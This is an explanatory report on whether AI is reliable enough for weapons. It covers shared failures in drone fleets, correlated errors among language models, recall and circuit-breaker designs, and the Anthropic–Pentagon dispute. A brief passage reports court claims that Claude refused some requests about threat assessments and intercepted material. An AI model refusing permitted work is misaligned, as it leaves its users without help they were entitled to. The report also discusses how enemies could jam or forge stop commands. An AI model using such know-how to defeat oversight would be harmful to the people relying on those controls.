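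Suppose ten missiles are approaching a base whose air defence system has lost some of its sensors but can still intercept six of the missiles. Switching the system off would raise the number of hits from four to ten. That is a good reason to keep it on if no friendly aircraft are nearby, but a much weaker one if the sky is as crowded with them as Iraq's was in 2003.

A drone that loses its link has several options:

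| What it does | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lands at once | It can't attack anyone | The enemy may capture it |
| Flies home | The army keeps the drone | The enemy can turn back a whole attack by jamming |
| Circles and waits | The link may return | The battery runs down and the enemy may shoot it down |
| Attacks the target its pilot chose | The mission may succeed | Nobody can call it off if civilians appear |
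| Looks for a new target | It may find one | Nobody checks its choice |

The drone's functions can be restricted separately. For example, it could keep flying and collecting pictures but lose permission to attack, or be allowed to attack only the target its pilot had already chosen. Sofia and colleagues recommend that a system monitor its own computing power, energy, bandwidth and confidence. When it can't rely on human control, it should follow a fallback plan that people wrote in advance. The plan should be cautious by default and return control to the operator as soon as the link or the system's confidence recovers.

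The paper also proposes letting systems adjust how much risk they accept during a mission. This is harder to defend, because a system under heavy attack would have reason to accept more risk just when its sensors were least reliable and its supervisors busiest, and an enemy could provoke that change deliberately. It would be safer for commanders to set the permitted range beforehand and for a simple monitor to enforce it. These are engineering proposals, and the paper acknowledges that much of the civilian technology behind them still needs testing under attack and jamming.

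Returning control "as soon as" confidence recovers also has a weakness, because confidence can recover while the classifier is still wrong. A drone that leaves a smoke cloud may become very confident that a bus is a military target. It could wait for a person's approval before regaining permission to attack, but under continuous jamming that approval may never come.

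## How can a fleet be built so that one flaw does not disable it?

A monitor can keep each drone inside its permitted area, but a flaw in a classifier that every drone carries can still affect the whole fleet. Redundancy, or having spare units that can do the job if one fails, works well against failures that strike one unit at a time but badly against failures with a shared cause.

### Why backups fail together

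Suppose a base has two sensors to detect incoming drones, and each fails in 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in 0.01% of attacks. But the same smoke may cover both sensors, or the same technician may have set both up wrongly.

The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, splits each unit's failures into a fraction β that strikes every unit at once and a remainder that strikes one unit alone. If each unit fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is roughly:

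β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

With *p* at 1% and β at 10%, this comes to about 0.11%, or 11 times the figure for independent failures. It is also almost what a correlation of 0.1 gave in the earlier example of two drones attacking one target. Adding more units barely helps:

| Number of units | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
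| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.10% |

The chance in the last column can't fall below β*p*, however many units the base buys. Reducing β to 1% would help far more than adding units, since two units would then fail together only 0.02% of the time.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, separate the root cause of a joint failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever the units share that exposes them all to that cause. For example, if two sensors fail because a technician set them both up wrongly, the root cause is the technician's mistake and the coupling factor is that one person set up both sensors. Engineers can prevent the joint failure by removing either.

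They usually estimate β with a checklist, such as the one in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors and 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that process their signals. These figures for industrial equipment would be much too low for copies of a classifier, because β is 100% when the copies receive the same picture.

### Programs written by separate teams

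One way to reduce β is to make the units different from each other. In N-version programming, several teams separately write their own versions of the same program, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. This works best if the teams make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using a simplified anti-missile system. Students at two American universities, working alone from the same specification, wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

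Individually, 23 of the programs succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program, and these shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. The specification was clear about what to check, so the most likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

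Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the experiment covered only one small program. They concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

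*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages were combined to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 cases out of a million, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs used the wrong circle in the same geometry problem, and changing the agent or the language didn't remove the overlap.

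Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that followed the majority. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting removed that program's unusual errors but not the ones it shared with other programs. Groups that failed at least once averaged about 416 failures, close to the worst group's 419.

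*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs, voting gave less than 30% of the gain expected from independent failures.

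### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, but some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than that. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may grow as models improve.

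A vote among many models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. Part of the shortfall probably comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones.

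*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much adding models helps when their errors are correlated. If the errors of *N* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to about *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] independent judges. Errors from copies of one model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Across four model families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten mixed models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number equivalent to only 2.5. These were small open models answering questions about popular misconceptions, which may raise the correlation.

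People seem to differ from one another more than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three leading labs, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested object detectors, which are closer to what a drone carries, in a driving simulator. One detector handled 81% of objects correctly. With five different detectors, at least one was correct on 96% of objects, but all five were correct on only 63%. A drone needs a rule for choosing between them, and much of the benefit is lost in that step. On a standard accuracy score, the best single detector got 0.588. A vote among four got 0.609, and adding a fifth lowered the score to 0.559.

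### Which differences help most?

For image classifiers, the best-supported way to keep models from making the same errors is to train them on different data. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 models. Errors overlapped most between models that differed only in their random starting numbers. They overlapped less when the models differed in settings, less again for architecture and then training objective, and least for training data. Combining two very differently trained models, each about 76% accurate, raised accuracy to 83.4%.

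Evidence is mixed on whether networks with different architectures, or internal designs, make different errors. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) found that changing the architecture reduced the similarity of errors barely more than trivial changes did. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), training one architecture on two datasets led to less similar errors than training two architectures on the same data. But architecture did matter in the driving simulator. In the best pair of detectors with unlike designs, at least one was right on 93% of objects, compared with 84% to 85% for pairs from the same YOLO family.

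Adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar, probably helps most against smoke and darkness, because no classifier can recover what a camera didn't record. Extra cameras help less. In the simulator, using five camera positions with one detector raised the share from 81% to 90%.

Buying from a different supplier is the weakest protection by itself. In Kim and colleagues' two sets of exam questions, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 and 7 percentage points, so changing company removes little of the overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives a likely reason: vendors train on overlapping public data, build on common models and use the same tests.

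A military would do better to measure how much its models' failures overlap than to rely on labels. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a compression program to measure similarities in the written answers of 38 models. On separate tests, failures were 48% less correlated in the least similar pairs than in the most similar ones. Nobody seems to have tried this on military classifiers, but an army could simply give two candidates the same difficult pictures and count the errors they share.

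### One type of drone or four?

Suppose an army can buy 1,000 identical drones or four types of 250. On each mission, every type has a 1% chance of meeting something that disables all the drones of that type, independently of the other types:

| | 1,000 identical drones | Four types of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones left when one type fails | 0 | 750 |
| Average loss per mission | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one type fails | 1% | 3.9% |
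| Chance of losing 500 or more | 1% | 0.06% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 million |

The mixed fleet has more failures, but each disables fewer drones. Whether that is better depends on how many drones the mission needs. If it needs 600, the identical fleet falls short on 1 mission in 100 and the mixed one on about 1 in 1,700. If it needs 800, losing any one type leaves too few, so the mixed fleet falls short almost four times as often as the identical one. If the flaw makes drones attack friendly troops, the mixed fleet likewise has more incidents, each involving a quarter as many drones.

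The figure in the last row also depends heavily on the four types failing independently. If a tenth of each type's failures come from a cause that all four share, such as one archive of training pictures, the chance of losing the whole fleet rises to about 1 in 1,000. Russia and Ukraine already have diverse drone fleets, as CNAS notes, but drones from different makers may carry the same guidance module.

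Testing can't easily show whether the types fail independently. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 missions together without a joint failure to show that two types fail together less than once in 1,000 missions. For much rarer failures, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

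Four types also cost more to run. Crews need four sets of training and spare parts, and a mechanic who knows one type may damage another. Rausand and Lundteigen mention that some industries avoid diversity for this reason. If 3,000 test flights are split equally among the four types, each gets 750. Even if none fail, 750 flights rule out only failure rates above 1 in 250, while 3,000 flights of a single type would rule out rates above 1 in 1,000.

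Interoperability also suffers, as in the CNAS scenario where two makers' munitions classify the same vehicle differently. CNAS suggests that developers share simulation tools so their systems work together. That is sensible, but a gap in the shared simulator could leave the same weakness in all four types.

If drones have to agree among themselves without a trusted referee, four types may also be the minimum. A group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones, a classic result in computing that *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies to AI systems. When all drones of one type can be wrong at once, each type counts as roughly one member, so tolerating one faulty type takes four types.

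### Staged updates and rollback

Even a mixed fleet can fail together if every drone installs the same bad update at once, as the computers running CrowdStrike's software did. An army could instead stage the update, installing it on 10 drones, then 100 more, then the remaining 890, and stopping if the early ones have problems.

If the update makes drones crash on 5% of flights, ten drones that fly five times each have a 92% chance of revealing the flaw. If the flaw occurs once in 1,000 flights, the chance is only 5%. Staging also will not reveal a flaw that only smoke triggers if the first ten drones fly in clear air.

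Rollback means returning to the previous version of the software. The drone has to keep a copy of that version on board, with a small separate program to restore it, because software that has crashed can't repair itself. Rollback for an AI agent also has to include its memory, since old software with a corrupted memory may still misbehave. Richard and colleagues include staged fielding among the ways to keep collecting evidence about AI agents after approval.

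The main drawback of staging an update is delay. In the earlier example, where an enemy introduces a new trick every 60 days and the army is vulnerable for 40 of them, four days of staging would raise the 40 to 44. Rolling back an update also brings back any weakness it was meant to fix. For a while the fleet runs two versions, which may not work well together, although they are less likely to share every flaw.

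### Separate networks

Splitting 1,000 drones evenly among four networks stops a false order or a computer virus in one network from reaching the other 750 drones. It doesn't help with a flaw that is already in every drone, and if all four networks use the same satellite service, they will all fail when that service fails.

Splitting a fleet into separate networks makes cooperation harder. A drone in one network can't pass a target to a drone in another, and two groups may waste munitions on the same truck. More seriously, a group that doesn't know where a friendly patrol is may attack it. A reasonable compromise is a gateway that passes only a few fixed kinds of message, such as the positions of friendly forces. The networks would share this gateway, so it needs to be simple enough to check thoroughly.

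### Unconfirmed reports and their origins

An army can limit how far a report travels within a network before someone confirms it. In the earlier example with faster spread, one error reached an average of 171 systems after ten steps. If software blocked unconfirmed reports after two steps, the average would be about five.

The rule also delays true reports. If confirmation takes four minutes and a rocket launcher drives away after three, the report arrives too late. A better rule would let units share unconfirmed reports and take cover at once, but forbid them to attack until the reports are confirmed.

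Confirmation by a second AI model may add little. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even different models can fail together when they all read the same corrupted evidence. The records of origin that prevent double counting should therefore list the sensor, software version and database behind each report. If engineers find a flaw in a classifier, they can trace and recheck every report it produced.

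These records take up bandwidth, and allies have to agree on a format. Intelligence agencies may also refuse to name their sources. A code number for each source would let software detect that two reports came from the same source without revealing its identity.

### Automatic pauses

US stock exchanges use automatic "circuit breakers" to stop trading after a sharp fall. A 7% drop in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close normally halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% drop ends it for the day. A similar circuit breaker for drones could stop all attacks when something looks wrong, much as runtime assurance does for a single machine, and keep them stopped until a person has checked.

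Suppose a fleet normally averages ten attacks per ten-minute block, at random times, and the breaker trips at the 22nd attack in any block. It would trip by chance about once every ten days. If a fault made 100 drones attack within one block, the breaker would stop them after 22 attacks, provided the order reached them in time. Drones without a communications link would need their own limits on attacks.

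Real attacks come in bursts during an offensive, though, rather than at random, so commanders would have to raise the limit beforehand. A patient enemy would wait until then to exploit a shared flaw. The enemy could also trip the breaker by sending out many cheap decoys. A better trigger might be a sudden jump in the share of vehicles that the software classes as military, or any reported hit near friendly troops.

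China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker for stock trading in January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days, partly because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. Commanders who expected a pause might similarly rush their attacks. Air defences would also need a different rule, because an attack drone that pauses may only miss a target, but a pause in air defence during a missile attack on a base could kill many people.

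### The recall dilemma

A command that stops every drone at once is the most direct protection against a mass failure. It is also a shared point of failure and an obvious target, because an enemy who can send or block it controls the whole fleet. The two basic designs have opposite weaknesses:

| What happens | Drones attack until told to stop | Drones stop unless someone renews permission |
|---|---|---|
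| The enemy jams the link | Nobody can stop a faulty fleet | A healthy fleet stops attacking |
| The enemy forges a message | A false stop disarms the fleet | A false renewal keeps a faulty fleet attacking |
| Headquarters is destroyed | Drones continue without control | Drones stop when their permission runs out |

Commanders who use renewable permission must choose how long each permission lasts. If it lasts 15 minutes, a faulty drone that fires every ten minutes can make one or two more wrong attacks after commanders stop renewing permission. If it lasts three hours, the fleet could keep operating through an outage as long as Starlink's in July 2025, but a faulty drone could fire all six of its missiles.

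Splitting the stop command across separate channels limits how much of the fleet one failure or stolen code can affect. Suppose a stop command gets through 95% of the time. With one channel for all 1,000 drones, there is a 5% chance that none of them stop. With four independent channels, each controlling 250 drones, that chance is below 1 in 100,000, and an enemy who steals one channel's code can disarm only a quarter of the fleet. But all four groups stop only 81% of the time, so a partial failure becomes more likely. One powerful jammer might also block all four channels.

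The army can also limit the damage from a false stop. If the stop order tells drones to hold fire and keep flying rather than land, commanders can reverse it. The receiver for the order should be separate from the drone's main computer, so that it still works if the computer crashes. But every drone will probably carry the same receiver, so a flaw in it could affect the whole fleet.

For drones that search for their own targets, renewable permission is probably the better choice, since a false stop usually only delays an attack. An air defence system should keep working until someone tells it to stop, because an enemy is likely to jam its link just when people need it most. If the link is jammed, a crew beside the system can still switch it off by hand.

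## Are present AI systems reliable enough for use in weapons?

Monitors, mixed fleets and stop commands limit the harm from errors, but some errors remain, and a military has to decide whether it can accept them. The answer depends on the weapon and on what would happen without it. Software that follows a vehicle a pilot has already chosen is probably reliable enough for many uses at the front. There is much less evidence that a general-purpose model can safely choose targets by itself.

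### Do machines make fewer mistakes than people?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do. A frightened soldier may shoot at a movement in a doorway because waiting could be fatal. A robot's designers can make it wait, since its owners lose only a machine if it waits too long. A robot also doesn't get tired or want revenge for a dead friend. Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, who make many mistakes, so by his standard a robot doesn't have to be perfect. If it would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same place, sending soldiers instead would lead to avoidable civilian deaths.

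Some governments make similar claims. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to UN talks, American diplomats argued that the technology could help armies comply with humanitarian law, which protects civilians and the wounded in war. Russia's delegate saw big advantages of the same kind in September 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

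Fear and tiredness cause only some wrong attacks, though. The school in Minab was on the target list because of an old database entry, and a robot working from that entry would have attacked it too. A drone pilot several kilometres away isn't in immediate danger either, so remote control already provides part of the benefit Arkin describes, at least until jamming cuts the link. Learned systems also make mistakes that a calm person wouldn't. Nobody seems to have published error rates for soldiers and learned weapons doing the same task in the same conditions. Arkin's argument is therefore a good reason to think machines could do better than soldiers, but not evidence that present ones do.

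Scharre replies that a system with a lower average error rate can still have a larger worst-case failure, as in the earlier example of 1,000 software pilots with one shared flaw. Over a campaign of 100 missions, one a day, the human pilots in that example make about 2,000 wrong attacks. The software has a 63% chance of at least one disastrous mission, and each such mission adds 1,000 wrong attacks.

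So the software makes fewer wrong attacks even in a campaign with one disaster. Scharre's reply favours the human pilots here only if 1,000 wrong attacks in one day are worse than the same number spread over months. They often are, because an army that hits 1,000 of its own vehicles in a morning may lose the battle, and a mass attack across a border could start a war. Scattered errors also give commanders time to notice a pattern. But a civilian's death is just as bad whether the other wrong attacks happen that day or months apart. The reply is therefore strongest for fratricide and escalation, and weaker for errors that kill a few civilians at a time.

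### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

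Anthropic's argument about weapons rested largely on reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that these weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't exist yet.

Amodei thought such weapons might prove critical for national defence, and he called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon hadn't accepted. The statement gives no error rate and doesn't say how reliable a model would need to be, so the claim is hard to test, though the Vals results from November are consistent with it.

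Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, responded by calling Amodei a liar with a "God complex", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The department's more substantial answer was that a private supplier shouldn't dictate how the armed forces use technology they have bought. This argument is about authority, and it could be right even if the models are too inaccurate for weapons, because the Pentagon could insist on making that judgement itself.

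The government argued in court that the restrictions were themselves a reliability problem. *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, reports that the Justice Department said the restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a PJ Media opinion article, reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence.

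Both sides worried that a system would not do what its users require, but they had different failures in mind. Suppose an officer asks a model to assess 100 possible threats, and it refuses five and gets another five wrong. Anthropic was worried about the wrong answers, which could kill people if no one checks them, while the Pentagon was worried about the refusals, which could also kill people if a threat is real and time is short. Removing the restrictions might get the model to answer the five it refused, but those answers could still be wrong.

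Contractual restrictions are also more predictable than refusals by the model. A commander who has read the contract knows that Claude isn't available for fully autonomous weapons and can plan for that. It is much harder to plan for Claude refusing to summarise an intercepted message in the middle of an operation.

The courts have not settled the reliability question, because the cases concern whether the government could lawfully label Anthropic a supply chain risk. It did so under two different laws:

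- In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how the technology works, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).
- In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national security tasks, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

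Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court did not seem to have decided by early December.

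### Bans, tests and regulation

Anthropic's exception covered weapons that fire by themselves, not software that helps people choose targets. In March, the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, considers the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support systems superficial. The main difference is that with decision support, a person approves each strike, and that person may have automation bias. Khlaaf argues that models too unreliable for autonomous weapons are also too unreliable for decision support.

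Whether that follows depends on how many errors people catch. If 10% of a model's proposed targets are wrong, analysts who catch nine errors in ten reduce that to 1%, but those who catch one in ten reduce it only to 9%. The experiments with cadets and Israeli personnel don't show how many errors an analyst catches after weeks of work under time pressure. An army can't answer Khlaaf's argument well unless it can measure how many errors its own analysts catch.

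Khlaaf's claims about the technology are less convincing. Khlaaf writes that generative AI fabricates outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", and is unlikely to solve tasks that differ from its training data. Khlaaf doesn't tie the 50% figure to any task. The best agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested completed about 80% of their tasks, though that success rate would still be far too low for choosing buildings to bomb.

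Cummings agrees that generative AI and agents are highly unsuitable for weapons, because their behaviour varies and they can't reliably check their own work. But she wants AI in weapons generally to be strictly governed and tested rather than banned, because civilians use the technology so widely. A ban on AI image recognition in weapons would be hard to enforce, since a cheap computer sold for robotics can also guide a drone.

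Cummings recommends that governments build physical test ranges for AI and agree on standard evaluations with other countries, because simulation alone could miss catastrophic faults. Allies could reasonably share a range for testing drones in smoke and heavy jamming, but rivals are unlikely to show each other where their weapons fail. Even a very good range can't show that a system fails less than once in a million decisions, so strict testing requirements might in effect ban some uses.

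Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to regulatory definitions that apply only to "full autonomy", because these leave out most of the systems now in use. They propose extra oversight for any system that both depends on machine learning in a way that creates risks, such as misidentifying targets or getting worse in unfamiliar places, and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if only by advising a person.

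On these criteria, Maven and a drone with learned terminal guidance would both qualify, while Harpy would not. That fits the evidence better than a rule based on whether a person or the system fires the weapon. The criteria would also exclude the hand-written Patriot software behind the 2003 shootings, so the proposal is a sensible addition to ordinary weapons testing but can't replace it. It also leaves open how reliable a system must be when regulators examine it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers involved throughout, partly because current certification procedures have few measures suited to learned systems.

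### The military case for accepting the risk

A commander can want autonomous weapons without believing they are very reliable. If jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, the drone will probably crash unless it can finish the attack alone.

Suppose an army sends 100 drones at rocket launchers and jamming cuts the links to 60 of them. Without autonomy, the army loses those 60 drones without hitting a launcher. With autonomy, 45 of them hit a launcher, 12 miss and three hit something else. The 45 hits may easily justify the three wrong attacks if those hit abandoned trucks in an empty field, but may not if they hit ambulances. It also matters how many people the launchers would have killed. The case for autonomy is strongest when a pilot has chosen the target before losing the link, and weaker when the drone has to find one.

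Another reason to use autonomous weapons is that the enemy may have them. An army whose drones stop working under jamming is at a disadvantage against one, such as Russia's, with drones that can find targets by themselves. A large attack by such drones may also come too fast for gunners to aim at each one, which makes the case for automatic defences particularly strong. But an enemy's use of autonomy doesn't make an army's own weapons more accurate, and a drone that attacks its own side helps the enemy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that governments unsure how much these weapons matter may overestimate them for fear of investing too little, and so speed up an arms race.

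Delaying a new system also leads to deaths if the system works, as in the earlier example of a defence that would save five soldiers a month. Ukraine has more reason than most countries to want weapons quickly, yet at the UN talks its delegate asked to keep a requirement that they be predictable and reliable. The delegate called this common sense, since any responsible user of such a weapon has to care about both (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). An army under attack may accept more risk than one at peace, but it still needs to know how large the risk is.

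### Why "reliable enough" has no single threshold

Suppose that, on average, attacking a real target saves *B* lives and attacking a wrong one takes *H* lives. If the chance that the target is real is *p*, an attack saves more lives than it takes, on average, when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means *p* must be above *H* / (*B* + *H*).

The table applies this to three uses of AI. The numbers of lives are made up:

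| | Anti-missile gun on a ship | Drone over a trench line | Target list for a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | It may shoot down a friendly aircraft | It may hit a friendly soldier, a medic or someone surrendering | A strike may kill families, and the same error may affect many entries |
| Alternatives | Almost none once the missile is close | Artillery, a piloted drone or waiting | Checking again, waiting or dropping the target |
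| Reversibility | The crew can switch the gun off but can't recall its shells | A pilot can abort while the link works | Staff can correct the list until the strike, but not afterwards |
| Lives saved by a correct attack | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives lost in a wrong attack | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Chance of being right needed to break even | 4% | 50% | 95% |

The same gun can need very different thresholds in different situations. If the approaching object might be an airliner with 290 people on board, like the one the *Vincennes* shot down, the break-even chance rises from 4% to 85%. A captain might therefore leave the gun on automatic in an empty sea during a missile attack, but not beside a busy air route.

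AI systems need to be even more reliable when there is a good alternative to acting on their output immediately. Suppose an entry on the city list has a 96% chance of being right. Striking at once saves an average of 0.16 lives, which is slightly better than doing nothing. If the target stayed where it was, a check that caught every error would raise that average to 0.96, so it would be wrong to skip the check even at 96% reliability. The ship's crew doesn't have time for such a check, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1,500 metres in five seconds.

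This arithmetic isn't a legal test. Humanitarian law requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify a target, so the 50% in the middle column doesn't make it lawful for a drone to attack on even odds. The arithmetic also counts all lives equally, whereas the law gives civilians protections that soldiers don't have.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a simpler rule in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These are very likely to be lawful targets whenever a weapon finds them, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. The ICRC would also ban the use of autonomous weapons against people, because it finds it hard to imagine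 realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't put civilians or wounded and surrendering soldiers at significant risk.

Under these rules, the gun could fire at missiles, and the drone could attack a tank but not the soldiers in the trench. The rules wouldn't cover the city list if people ordered each strike, although it may be the most dangerous of the three. The rules also don't prevent recognition errors, since a drone allowed to attack only tanks can still mistake a bus for one. They do make the software's task easier, because a tank looks much the same whatever its crew intends, while a soldier who has just decided to surrender may look like one who hasn't.

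### What the UN talks have agreed

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drew up elements for a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so a few countries can remove a sentence that most others support.

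An early version of the draft required countries to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for them. That sentence had been removed by January 2026, when Human Rights Watch asked for its return in *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). According to the ICRC, the July draft again required the weapons to identify, select and attack targets predictably and reliably. It also prohibited using them if their effects can't be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires.

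Delegates disagreed about the wording in early September. Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", since no weapon is perfectly predictable. Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are technical words without distinct legal meanings. In response to such doubts, a speaker from Utrecht University said the law already depends on predictability, because commanders can't judge whether an attack is proportionate unless they can foresee its effects. The speaker thought the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate also required predictability. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair acknowledged the next day that some delegations didn't regard these as agreed terms in humanitarian law, and offered a clarified version.

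That compromise failed, and the final report doesn't mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text as a whole. The report still affirms that human control and judgement are necessary, and restricts weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law. According to the chair, it also requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This requirement keeps part of the idea of predictability but sets no standard for how often a weapon may fail.

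The report is not legally binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

In November, the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an instrument the month before. The ICRC still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. If the experts restore the deleted words, they will also have to decide how predictable and reliable a weapon has to be, a question that the United Arab Emirates and others kept raising in September.
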